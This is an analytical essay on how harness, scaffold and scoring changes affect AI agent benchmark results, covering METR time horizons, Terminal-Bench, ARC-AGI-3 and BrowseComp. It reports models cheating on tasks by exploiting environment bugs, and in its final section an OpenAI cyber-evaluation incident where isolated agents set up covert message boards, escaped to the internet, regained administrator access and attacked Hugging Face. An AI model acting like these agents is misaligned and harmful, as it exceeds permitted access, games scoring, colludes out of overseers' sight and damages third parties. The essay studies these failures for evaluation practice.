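A scaffold that lowers every model's score by ten points does not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know which model is best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how well model rankings agree between scaffolds. It reanalysed 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks on the leaderboard described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026).

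Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, resembles the agreement between two examiners marking the same pupils. With n tasks, it is

ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n).

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from different models being good at different tasks, S is the variance from different models suiting different scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. With many tasks, the terms divided by n become negligible and the reliability ρ approaches M/(M + S). If M is four times S, the reliability is 0.8, and two scaffolds give similar rankings. If S is four times M, the reliability is 0.2, and changing the scaffold can change which model appears best.

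The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Kapoor and colleagues had already observed that on Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with another, SeeAct. This could help explain the low value. A leaderboard using only one of these scaffolds would favour one company's models.

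Scaffolds can still affect scores on CORE-Bench Hard, despite its high inter-scaffold reliability. A scaffold built for that benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the repair described earlier, which combined a new scaffold with fairer marking, more than doubled one model's score. A change that raises all the models' scores by similar amounts doesn't reduce the reliability, because the models stay in the same order. But if evaluators made that change after testing half of the models, the ranking would be wrong even on a benchmark with perfect inter-scaffold reliability.

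Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Adding tasks would not help much with scaffold effects. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of Online-Mind2Web's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability here is a related measure of how well a ranking based on the leaderboard's few scaffolds would hold for scaffolds in general.

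### The same score from different tasks

An agent's average score can stay the same even when its results on individual tasks change. For example, an agent might attempt ten tasks with a ten-minute limit per command, then repeat them with a thirty-second limit.

| Tasks | Ten-minute limit | Thirty-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Solved | Solved |
| 5, 6 | Solved | Failed |
| 7, 8 | Failed | Solved |
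| 9, 10 | Failed | Failed |
| Score | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In tasks 5 and 6, the agent needs to run the full four-minute test suite to find a mistake, but the shorter limit cuts the suite off. In tasks 7 and 8, a command hangs, and the agent has enough time left to finish only under the shorter limit. The agent scores 60% under both limits, but four of the ten outcomes differ.

If, of n tasks, b succeed only under the old harness and c only under the new one, the score changes by (c − b)/n, while the share of outcomes that change is (b + c)/n. Here b and c are both 2, so the score doesn't change although 40% of the outcomes do. An evaluator who compares only the totals would conclude that the limit doesn't matter, and would misjudge whether the agent can make changes that require the full test suite.

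The results were similar on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where GLM-5.3 solved 12 tasks under Pi that it failed under OpenCode, and 11 under OpenCode that it failed under Pi. Its two scores differed by only 0.2 points, although the outcome changed on 23 tasks.

Chance could explain some or all of those 23 changes, because Dan and colleagues counted only one attempt per task under each scaffold. In the ten-task example, suppose the agent had an even chance of solving each of tasks 5 to 8 under either limit. Two runs with the same limit would then differ in two outcomes on average. To separate the effect of the harness from chance, researchers have to repeat the runs under each harness and see whether the outcomes of the same tasks keep changing.

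Researchers can also check whether several models gain or lose on the same tasks when the scaffold changes. Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model, after allowing for the overall strength of each. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that scaffolds change which tasks agents solve.

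### Finished harnesses and mid-campaign changes

Most of these researchers compared finished harnesses, whereas an evaluator revising a test usually changes a few settings in one harness. Goose and OpenCode differ in their tools, context management and stopping rules, so comparing them can't show how a longer time limit would affect either one. A single setting will often matter less than a new scaffold, but the GIMP runs suggest that one missing time limit can determine a task's outcome, and Anthropic found a six-point effect from resource limits alone.

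Researchers in these experiments also usually finalize each version of the harness before the runs that count, whereas a mid-campaign revision happens between such runs. For example, some of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 environments failed to install Pi or OpenCode. Dan and colleagues repaired them before the runs and used the repaired versions for all nine combinations of model and scaffold, so the repair couldn't favour any one combination.

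Starace had to change the harness during the study. Starace installed a patch for the software fault before the third attempt at each question. The patch removed one error but not the underlying problem, and 314 faulty records remained. Some runs had also failed because the text exceeded the model's context window. When Starace repeated the failed runs, the harness deleted the oldest tool results once the text reached 200,000 tokens. Runs that had already finished had used the old rule and were not repeated.

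Cutting old tool results can change the agent's behaviour as well as prevent a crash. The new rule also applied only to runs that had failed the first time, which are unlikely to be typical. Starace disclosed both changes and reported the results with and without the runs affected by the software fault. But these results don't show what either change did, because Starace didn't run the same questions with and without each change to measure its effect.

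Keeping the model fixed is difficult. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name. Services that route requests to several providers could also supply versions of a model at different numerical precisions. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by sending every request to the model's own developer. Vats and Golev left the choice of provider to the routing service's default settings.

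None of these experiments measured carry-over from one task to the next. Vats and Golev gave each task its own sandbox, and Yao and colleagues used an isolated workspace for every configuration. Isolation is good practice for comparing harnesses, but it removes the leftover files that could carry an effect into a later run.

The closest evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro V2, by Dan and colleagues, where files left by an agent affected the grading of its own work. In 44 runs, the agent had edited files that the grader also needed to change, so the grader could not install its tests. Some agents couldn't download a software package, so they made a fake version outside the part of the project they were submitting. Their solutions passed in the original sandbox but failed in a clean one. These results show that leftover files can change a grade, but not that they change what a later agent does.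 To measure that, researchers would have to run the same tasks in several orders, wiping the sandbox between tasks in some runs and keeping it in others.

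## Evaluators' comparisons before and after a revision

When an organisation revises an AI test, it can run the old and new versions on the same models before it publishes new results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so in January 2026, when it replaced its harness and many of its tasks at about the same time.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers run each task six times and fit a logistic curve that relates success to how long the task takes a human expert. Such a curve can take the form

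p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>β</sup>),

where t is the human time, H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A small change in success rates can move the horizon a long way. Suppose β is 1 and H is 120 minutes. The model then completes two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks. If a new harness cuts the odds of success by a quarter on every task, the horizon falls to 90 minutes. Success on two-hour tasks falls from 50% to 43%, and success on two-minute tasks stays at about 98%.

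### From Vivaria to Inspect

METR replaced Vivaria, the system it had built in 2023, with UK AISI's Inspect. To isolate the effect of the switch, METR compared five models on the original 170 tasks under both systems.

| Model | Time horizon under Vivaria, minutes (confidence interval) | Time horizon under Inspect, minutes (confidence interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) | −35% |
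| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) | −7% |

The overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the move made no difference, because the intervals include uncertainty about which tasks happen to be in the suite. Both systems ran the same tasks, so that uncertainty largely cancels out in a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each task.

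The gain from pairing is large because tasks differ widely in difficulty. METR found, for example, that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In an invented example, success rates vary between 170 tasks with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, but the difference between the two systems on the same task has a standard deviation of only 18. The standard error of the average difference is about 4.3 points if the evaluators ignore the pairing and 1.4 if they use it. A real difference of three points would be statistically significant only in the second analysis.

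In METR's paired t-tests, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, while the three Claude models showed no significant difference. If changing the harness had no effect on any of the five models, two or more tests would be significant at the 5% level only about 2% of the time. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that they performed slightly better with Vivaria's scaffold for an unknown reason.

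The paired test flagged o3, whose horizon fell by 17%, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon rose by 34%. The two measures can differ because the test compares average success over all the tasks, while the horizon depends on where the fitted curve crosses 50%. For a model as strong as Sonnet 4.5, that crossing depends heavily on the longer tasks, and the old suite had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more. A few changed results on long tasks could therefore raise the horizon by a third and barely affect the average.

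METR also compared the systems task by task. Scores were higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and on Inspect for 31. The difference was significant for only three tasks, and METR found no pattern in the outliers. With five models per task, this comparison could detect only large effects.

The Vivaria figures match the horizons METR had already published, including the one for o3 from April 2025. The Vivaria runs were therefore probably months older than the new ones, so a change in the hosted model could have contributed to the difference.

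### What changed with the tasks

METR also expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. It then ran three of the models on the new suite under both systems.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
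| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

The 16-minute gap for o3 shrank to three minutes and changed direction. Chance may account for much of this, since the same system would give a slightly different horizon on a second set of runs. The repairs to the tasks may also have narrowed the gap, though METR did not test this. If a task description is ambiguous, a small difference in the surrounding prompt could change how a model interprets it, and a clearer description would remove that effect.

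The harness's share of the revision to o3's time horizon depends on which change is calculated first. Switching the harness first lowers the horizon from 94 minutes to 78, and the new tasks then raise it to 119. Switching the tasks first raises it to 116, and the new harness then adds three minutes. Without results for all four combinations of harness and task set, METR would have seen only the rise from 94 to 119 minutes and could not have known that the new harness might have lowered the score.

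METR attributes most of the total revision to the new tasks and to noise in the runs, and only a small share to Inspect. The results for the three models in the second comparison support this, as does the 35% fall in the horizon of GPT-4 0314, an early version of GPT-4. METR apparently ran that model on the new tasks under Vivaria because it was about to be withdrawn, so Inspect can't have caused the fall. But the largest changes among the published estimates were a 57% fall for GPT-4 1106 and a 55% rise for GPT-5, and METR's attribution for these two models is based on results from other models, because its comparison of Vivaria and Inspect included neither.

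### The effect on the trend

METR uses time horizons mainly to estimate how fast AI is improving, and the revision changed that estimate more than it changed most individual models' standing. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For the trend since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days.

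The slope became steeper because the estimates for old models fell while those for recent models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the revised suite measures a slightly different trend. The two trends are also based on different sets of models because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others would have needed major scaffold changes.

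The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days in both versions. METR carried over the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the earliest points are identical in the two trends, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

In March 2026, METR made another correction without any new runs. It fixed a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. METR (2026) reported that the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which would make the trend somewhat flatter again. The largest cut was bigger than the change in o3's horizon on the old tasks when METR switched harnesses. One of the original paper's main authors had already cautioned, in a post by METR (2026), that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

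METR changed the suite again later in the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Repairs to Terminal-Bench

METR revised its tasks partly to cover longer work. The developers of Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark in Anthropic's memory experiment, revised theirs mostly to fix defects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated checks and a language model as a judge, and found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks.

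Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repaired version, 2.1, on 6 May and described three kinds of defect. Nine tasks depended on something outside the test environment that had changed since the developers built them. This was possible even though the environment images did not change, because the agents could reach the internet. Eight tasks had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of a different database system.

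Most of the agents that Terminal-Bench lists scored higher on the repaired version. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, about 12 points. Only 28 of the 89 tasks changed, so if its results on the other 61 stayed the same, its success rate on the changed tasks rose by about 38 points. A 12-point gain is larger than many of the gaps on a leaderboard, so switching versions partway through a campaign could have changed the agents' ranking.

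Buchanan and colleagues found that the ranking of 19 agents was nearly the same on the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.958. If d is the number of places an agent moves and n the number of agents, the correlation without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6∑d² / [n(n² − 1)].

For 19 agents, a rank correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, as they would if 12 agents each moved two places and the other seven didn't move. The order stayed broadly the same, but the top agent may have changed.

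The repairs also changed the agents' measured efficiency. Among the tasks that changed, 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts under version 2.0 were used on tasks that proved solvable under version 2.1. Under the new version, some agents solved more tasks with fewer tokens per task, while others solved more but less efficiently.

Scores on the repaired benchmark still depended on the scaffold. With the same OpenAI model, switching from Codex to the terminus-2 scaffold lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. When Buchanan and colleagues raised the budget for each task, the gap closed. They concluded that the agents under terminus-2 had scored lower because they ran out of time, not because they were less capable of the tasks. Changing only the time limit could therefore have made the scaffold look either very important or unimportant.

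### Choosing limits and deciding what to rerun

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team set resource limits using the method from Anthropic's memory experiment. They first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the agents should need, then chose limits tight enough to be practical but loose enough not to affect the final results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

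The time limit still affects some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time and used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Even if today's fastest models finish within the limit, a slower model added to the leaderboard later may not. The limit can also affect a run that finishes early, because since version 3.0 the prompt has told agents how long they have.

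The team also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, and it introduced version numbers that indicate what evaluators have to do after a change:

| Change | Example | What evaluators do with old runs |
|---|---|---|
| First number, such as 3.0 to 4.0 | New prompts, tools, data or resource limits | Run the agents again |
| Second number, such as 4.0 to 4.1 | A corrected verifier, the code that scores the result | Score the saved results again |
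| Third number | Updated documentation or a pinned dependency | Keep the old scores |

This rule separates changes that can affect an agent's behaviour from changes in marking. Terminal-Bench runs the verifier in a separate container from the agent and keeps the files each agent produced, so that runs can be marked again. *All evaluations*, a catalogue by the model-benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks as 4.0 with updated verifiers, so evaluators could mark existing runs again.

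Evaluators can safely treat pinning a dependency as a minor change only if they pin the version that the earlier runs used. Nine tasks in version 2.0 had drifted, and pinning one of them to its original package would have restored solutions that agents in recent runs could no longer reach. Removing a task does not by itself require new runs, because evaluators can leave it out of the old averages. Version 4.0 needed new runs because the resources also changed.

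### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The developers of Terminal-Bench replaced one version with another. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, instead decided in September 2026 to keep its old harness and report results from a second one alongside it. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people took.

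A dispute about memory led to the second harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, although the model could still see its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both features by keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. On the public games, its model GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model spent less time reasoning before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it followed more coherent strategies.

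OpenAI published only the combined effect, so the result does not show how much each setting contributed. It also measured the history limit in tokens instead of characters, which it considers nearly equivalent for these games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score.

ARC Prize's own tests of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, are stronger evidence. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release the model, gives results for six levels of reasoning effort under both harnesses.

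| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores under each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort seems to matter a great deal under the Standard harness and very little under the Provider Adapter, so a researcher testing whether more reasoning helps Astra would reach a different conclusion with each.

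Under the Standard harness, the model did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to write its ideas in the visible notes, which the harness keeps, while a model with a little private reasoning loses that reasoning after each move. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and a single score per setting is weak evidence for any explanation.

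ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal interface, where each model has to decide which notes to keep. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the context management its developer designed for it, which is closer to how people use the model in OpenAI's products. The two harnesses test different systems, so neither score is a correction of the other.

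Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had been scored under different harnesses. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this mistake. Under the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. Of the apparent 92-point improvement, 55 points therefore came from changing the model and the other 37 from changing Astra's harness and effort level.

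OpenAI also revised five figures in its launch post after publication, according to comparisons of archived copies that The Next Web cites. The hallucination rate listed for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. He proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

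### Three horizons from the same runs

Evaluators can also change a result by rescoring saved answers, without running the model again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two repairs to GraphWalks, a test in which a model finds points in a long list of connections. The published scoring code gave zero when the correct answer was an empty list and the model returned one. Anthropic could correct those scores from saved answers. The prompt was also unclear about whether to list only points exactly a given number of steps away or all points up to that distance, and some models had read it differently. Anthropic reworded the prompt, which required new runs.

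Changing how runs were scored had a much larger effect in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. It calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

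| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behavior was identical in all three cases. By comparison, the move to Inspect changed each model's horizon by at most about a third.

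An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters so much. Suppose a suite has five 16-hour tasks with six runs each. Of the 30 runs, the model solves the task honestly in nine, fails in nine and cheats in 12. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators exclude those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If these tasks alone determined the curve, with β equal to 1, the corresponding time horizons would be about 7, 16 and 37 hours. METR's suite has few very long tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative ones.

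Each rule for scoring a cheated attempt measures something slightly different. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out is fair only if the tasks where the model cheated were about as hard for it as similar tasks where it didn't, but a model may well cheat more often when it is stuck.

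METR considered none of the three figures robust, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. Forbidding a certain shortcut in the prompt could therefore change how the model behaves as well as how its runs are scored.

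### Marking again or running again

Anthropic used two methods to correct its results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require web searches. On 6 March 2026 it revised Claude Opus 4.6's scores after an improved check found correct answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. The correction covered a set-up in which a single agent does all the searching and one in which a coordinating agent can only assign work to other agents, which do the searching.

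For the single agent, Anthropic marked three newly found cases as wrong. For the group of agents, it blocked the pages that leaked information and reran 11 questions. The model still answered eight correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 records the same kind of correction.

| Model and set-up | Cases found | Correction | Still correct | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
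| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked wrong | – | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Run again | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked wrong | – | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Run again | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

For Opus, unintended solutions made up 0.24% of the single-agent runs and 0.87% of the others. It would be natural for several agents to produce more of them, because more searches mean more chances to come across a leak. But the numbers are small. If both set-ups were equally prone to the problem, each of the 14 cases would be equally likely to fall in either. A split at least as uneven as 3 and 11 would then occur with probability

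2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.057,

or about 6% of the time. That is suggestive but not enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

This calculation treats the cases as unrelated, although both set-ups attempted the same questions. A paired test would ignore any question that caused trouble in both, because it doesn't help show which set-up is worse. Removing one such question would leave a split of 2 and 10 and lower the probability to about 4%, while removing three would leave 0 and 8 and lower it to under 1%. Anthropic does not list the questions, so the evidence could be stronger than it appears.

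Sonnet's results were in the opposite direction, but its split of 9 and 11 is compatible with chance. For the two models together, a split as uneven as 12 and 22 would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The counts also may not be comparable, because Anthropic describes the single-agent cases as additional ones that its earlier check had missed, whereas the 11 in the other set-up may be all the cases it found. The true single-agent rates could therefore be higher than 0.24% and 0.71%.

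The choice of correction also affects the comparison between the set-ups. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of Opus's multi-agent cases wrong, the score would have been 85.94%, not 86.57%. The single agent's correction was harsher because it never got a second attempt at its three questions. The difference is only 0.63 percentage points, but it favours the set-up that already had the higher score.

Rerunning a question better shows what the model can do without the leak than marking it wrong, which assumes that the model would have failed. In the reruns, the two models together answered 13 of the 22 questions correctly, so it would have been inaccurate to count all of them as failures or all of them as successes. That rate of 59% is well below the overall scores of more than 80%. The questions where a model found an unintended solution were probably harder than average, perhaps because a long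 unsuccessful search gives an agent more opportunities to find a leak.

Opus's score is similar however its 11 cases are handled. It is 86.81% if they count as successes, 86.69% if they are left out, 86.57% if they are rerun and 85.94% if they count as failures. How cheating was treated mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol because its horizon estimate depended heavily on a few long tasks, whereas BrowseComp weights its 1,266 questions equally.

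One weakness of a rerun is that only the 11 affected questions used the updated list of blocked pages, so the final score combines two versions of the harness. Another is that the live web may have changed between the two attempts. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak that an agent can encounter while searching: a web address that reveals a benchmark's name or a question's number, a page that provides the context behind a question, and a page that gives the answer. Any of these could appear online during a campaign.

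Agents can add to the problem themselves. Suppose a shopping site creates a public page for every phrase typed into its search box, and an agent enters part of a test question there. If a search engine indexes the page, an agent in a later run may find it when searching for the same phrase. The page contains no answer, but it could act as a test cue by suggesting that others have been working on the same question. Anthropic's corrections do not break the cases down by source, so they can't show how often this happens. Wiping the sandbox would not remove the page, because it is on someone else's website. To keep it out of later runs, the evaluators would have to block it or let the agents search only a saved copy of the web.

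## The OpenAI cyber evaluation of July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI repaired a shared service in its test environment during a series of cybersecurity evaluations. On 8 July, agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages through the repaired service by a new route. Hundreds of them later took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators worked backwards from the damage, as the Apollo 13 and Chernobyl investigators had, but with far more detailed records.

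On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### The repair and the restart

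In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that many runs shared.

Agents had already misused this service. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

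| Date in July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | Heavy use by agents brings the package service down. |
| 5 and 6 | OpenAI takes the service offline and starts a rebuilt version. It removes a shared login from new runs, blocks known weak points and limits the requests that agents can make. |
| 7 | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 8 | Agents reach the internet just after midnight and later begin to communicate by a new route. |

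The restrictions mainly addressed a flaw that had given agents administrator access to the service. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI, and rebuilding the service erased the old messages only as a side effect.

The two accounts give different times for the start of the main new board. OpenAI's log has the first entry at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. Both are probably right, because the agent that started the board spent about seven hours testing what it could do there before asking other agents for help.

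Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, after another security alert, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

### What could have carried over

An earlier run can affect a later one through stored data or training. The rebuild removed the old messages but left the model's weights unchanged. Agents were communicating again within a day of the restart, so they did not need the old messages to communicate.

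The behaviour may have persisted because of training. OpenAI trained the model that drove the incident, an internal research model not intended for release, while the earlier message board and internet route existed. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to a reward. If an agent obtained a missing file from another agent and then completed its task, training would have strengthened whatever it did to get the file, and wiping the package service could not undo that effect.

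OpenAI later used automated monitors to review the written reasoning from one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during training. Agents also increasingly probed parts of the environment outside their tasks. OpenAI thinks the communication began because agents generalised from other training, in which OpenAI gave models a tool for working together.

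This evidence makes carry-over through training plausible but doesn't establish it. The model changed in many ways during that run, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model trained without the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that started the main board in July was at first trying to extract code or other information from the package service. According to its recorded reasoning, it thought of leaving messages after noticing signs that other agents were using the same service. An agent with no habit from training might have had the same idea, but this doesn't rule out carry-over, because a model can retain a habit without any record of how it acquired it.

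About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have run more copies of the internal model, so this split does not show that that model was more inclined to take part.

The events of 19 July are clearer evidence of carry-over through stored data. Agents in a separate evaluation run, using a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI could trace this access to the specific items left behind.

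### The tasks no model had solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the second figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

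OpenAI defined the set by results from before the incident, so the agents' behaviour in July could not have determined which tasks were in it. The association is therefore strong evidence that difficulty mattered. But some of the association may come from extra running time, because agents stop once they solve a task and can continue on an unsolvable one until their budget runs out.

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models found correct answers to some of these tasks in a way the developers did not intend, which was possible because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer.

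The agents did not know this. They had read the published description of ExploitGym, which includes a second check on whether the agent used the specified flaw. Many had already obtained the right answer illegitimately but expected to fail the second check, so they kept looking for ways around it. OpenAI concludes that this further effort did not raise their scores. The scoring rule the agents expected therefore affected their behaviour, even though it was not the rule in use.

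The two accounts differ on why agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary reason was to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. They did not check these classifications closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. If their reading is right, telling the agents how the scorer worked might have removed one reason for the attack.

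Participation also rose with reasoning effort, which OpenAI had set at several levels, some far above those in its products. More effort usually means a longer run and therefore more chances to find the board. If an agent has a probability q of finding it in any given hour, the probability that it has done so after k hours is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>.

If q is 1%, the probability of participation is 2% after two hours and 38% after 48. Participation can therefore rise substantially even if the agent behaves the same way every hour. OpenAI also reports that agents often turned to methods further outside the task as they went on, which would make participation rise even faster.

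### Whether the restrictions changed the behaviour

Agents had been communicating and reaching the internet without permission since May, in training and later in ExploitGym itself, so the restrictions cannot have started this behaviour. Looking only at 4 to 8 July could make the behaviour seem new and the restrictions seem to be its cause.

There is some support for the narrower claim that blocking the old route pushed agents towards a new one. OpenAI logged three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, soon after the rebuild, and agents succeeded two days later. It is natural for an agent to try something else when a request fails, as the agents with timeouts did.

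Other evidence weakens the claim. The agent that started the main board was initially looking for information in the package service, so it does not seem to have set out to replace a blocked channel. The agents also used several other channels in July. One appears to be the same as one in the only June transcript that Wijk and colleagues saw, so at least one old channel may have survived the repair.

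OpenAI had changed more than the restrictions. The rebuild emptied the message board, so agents had no existing board to join. An agent had to start a new one, and might have put it in a different place even if the old route had still worked. The runs launched from 7 July were also a new batch, with at least tens of thousands of agents.

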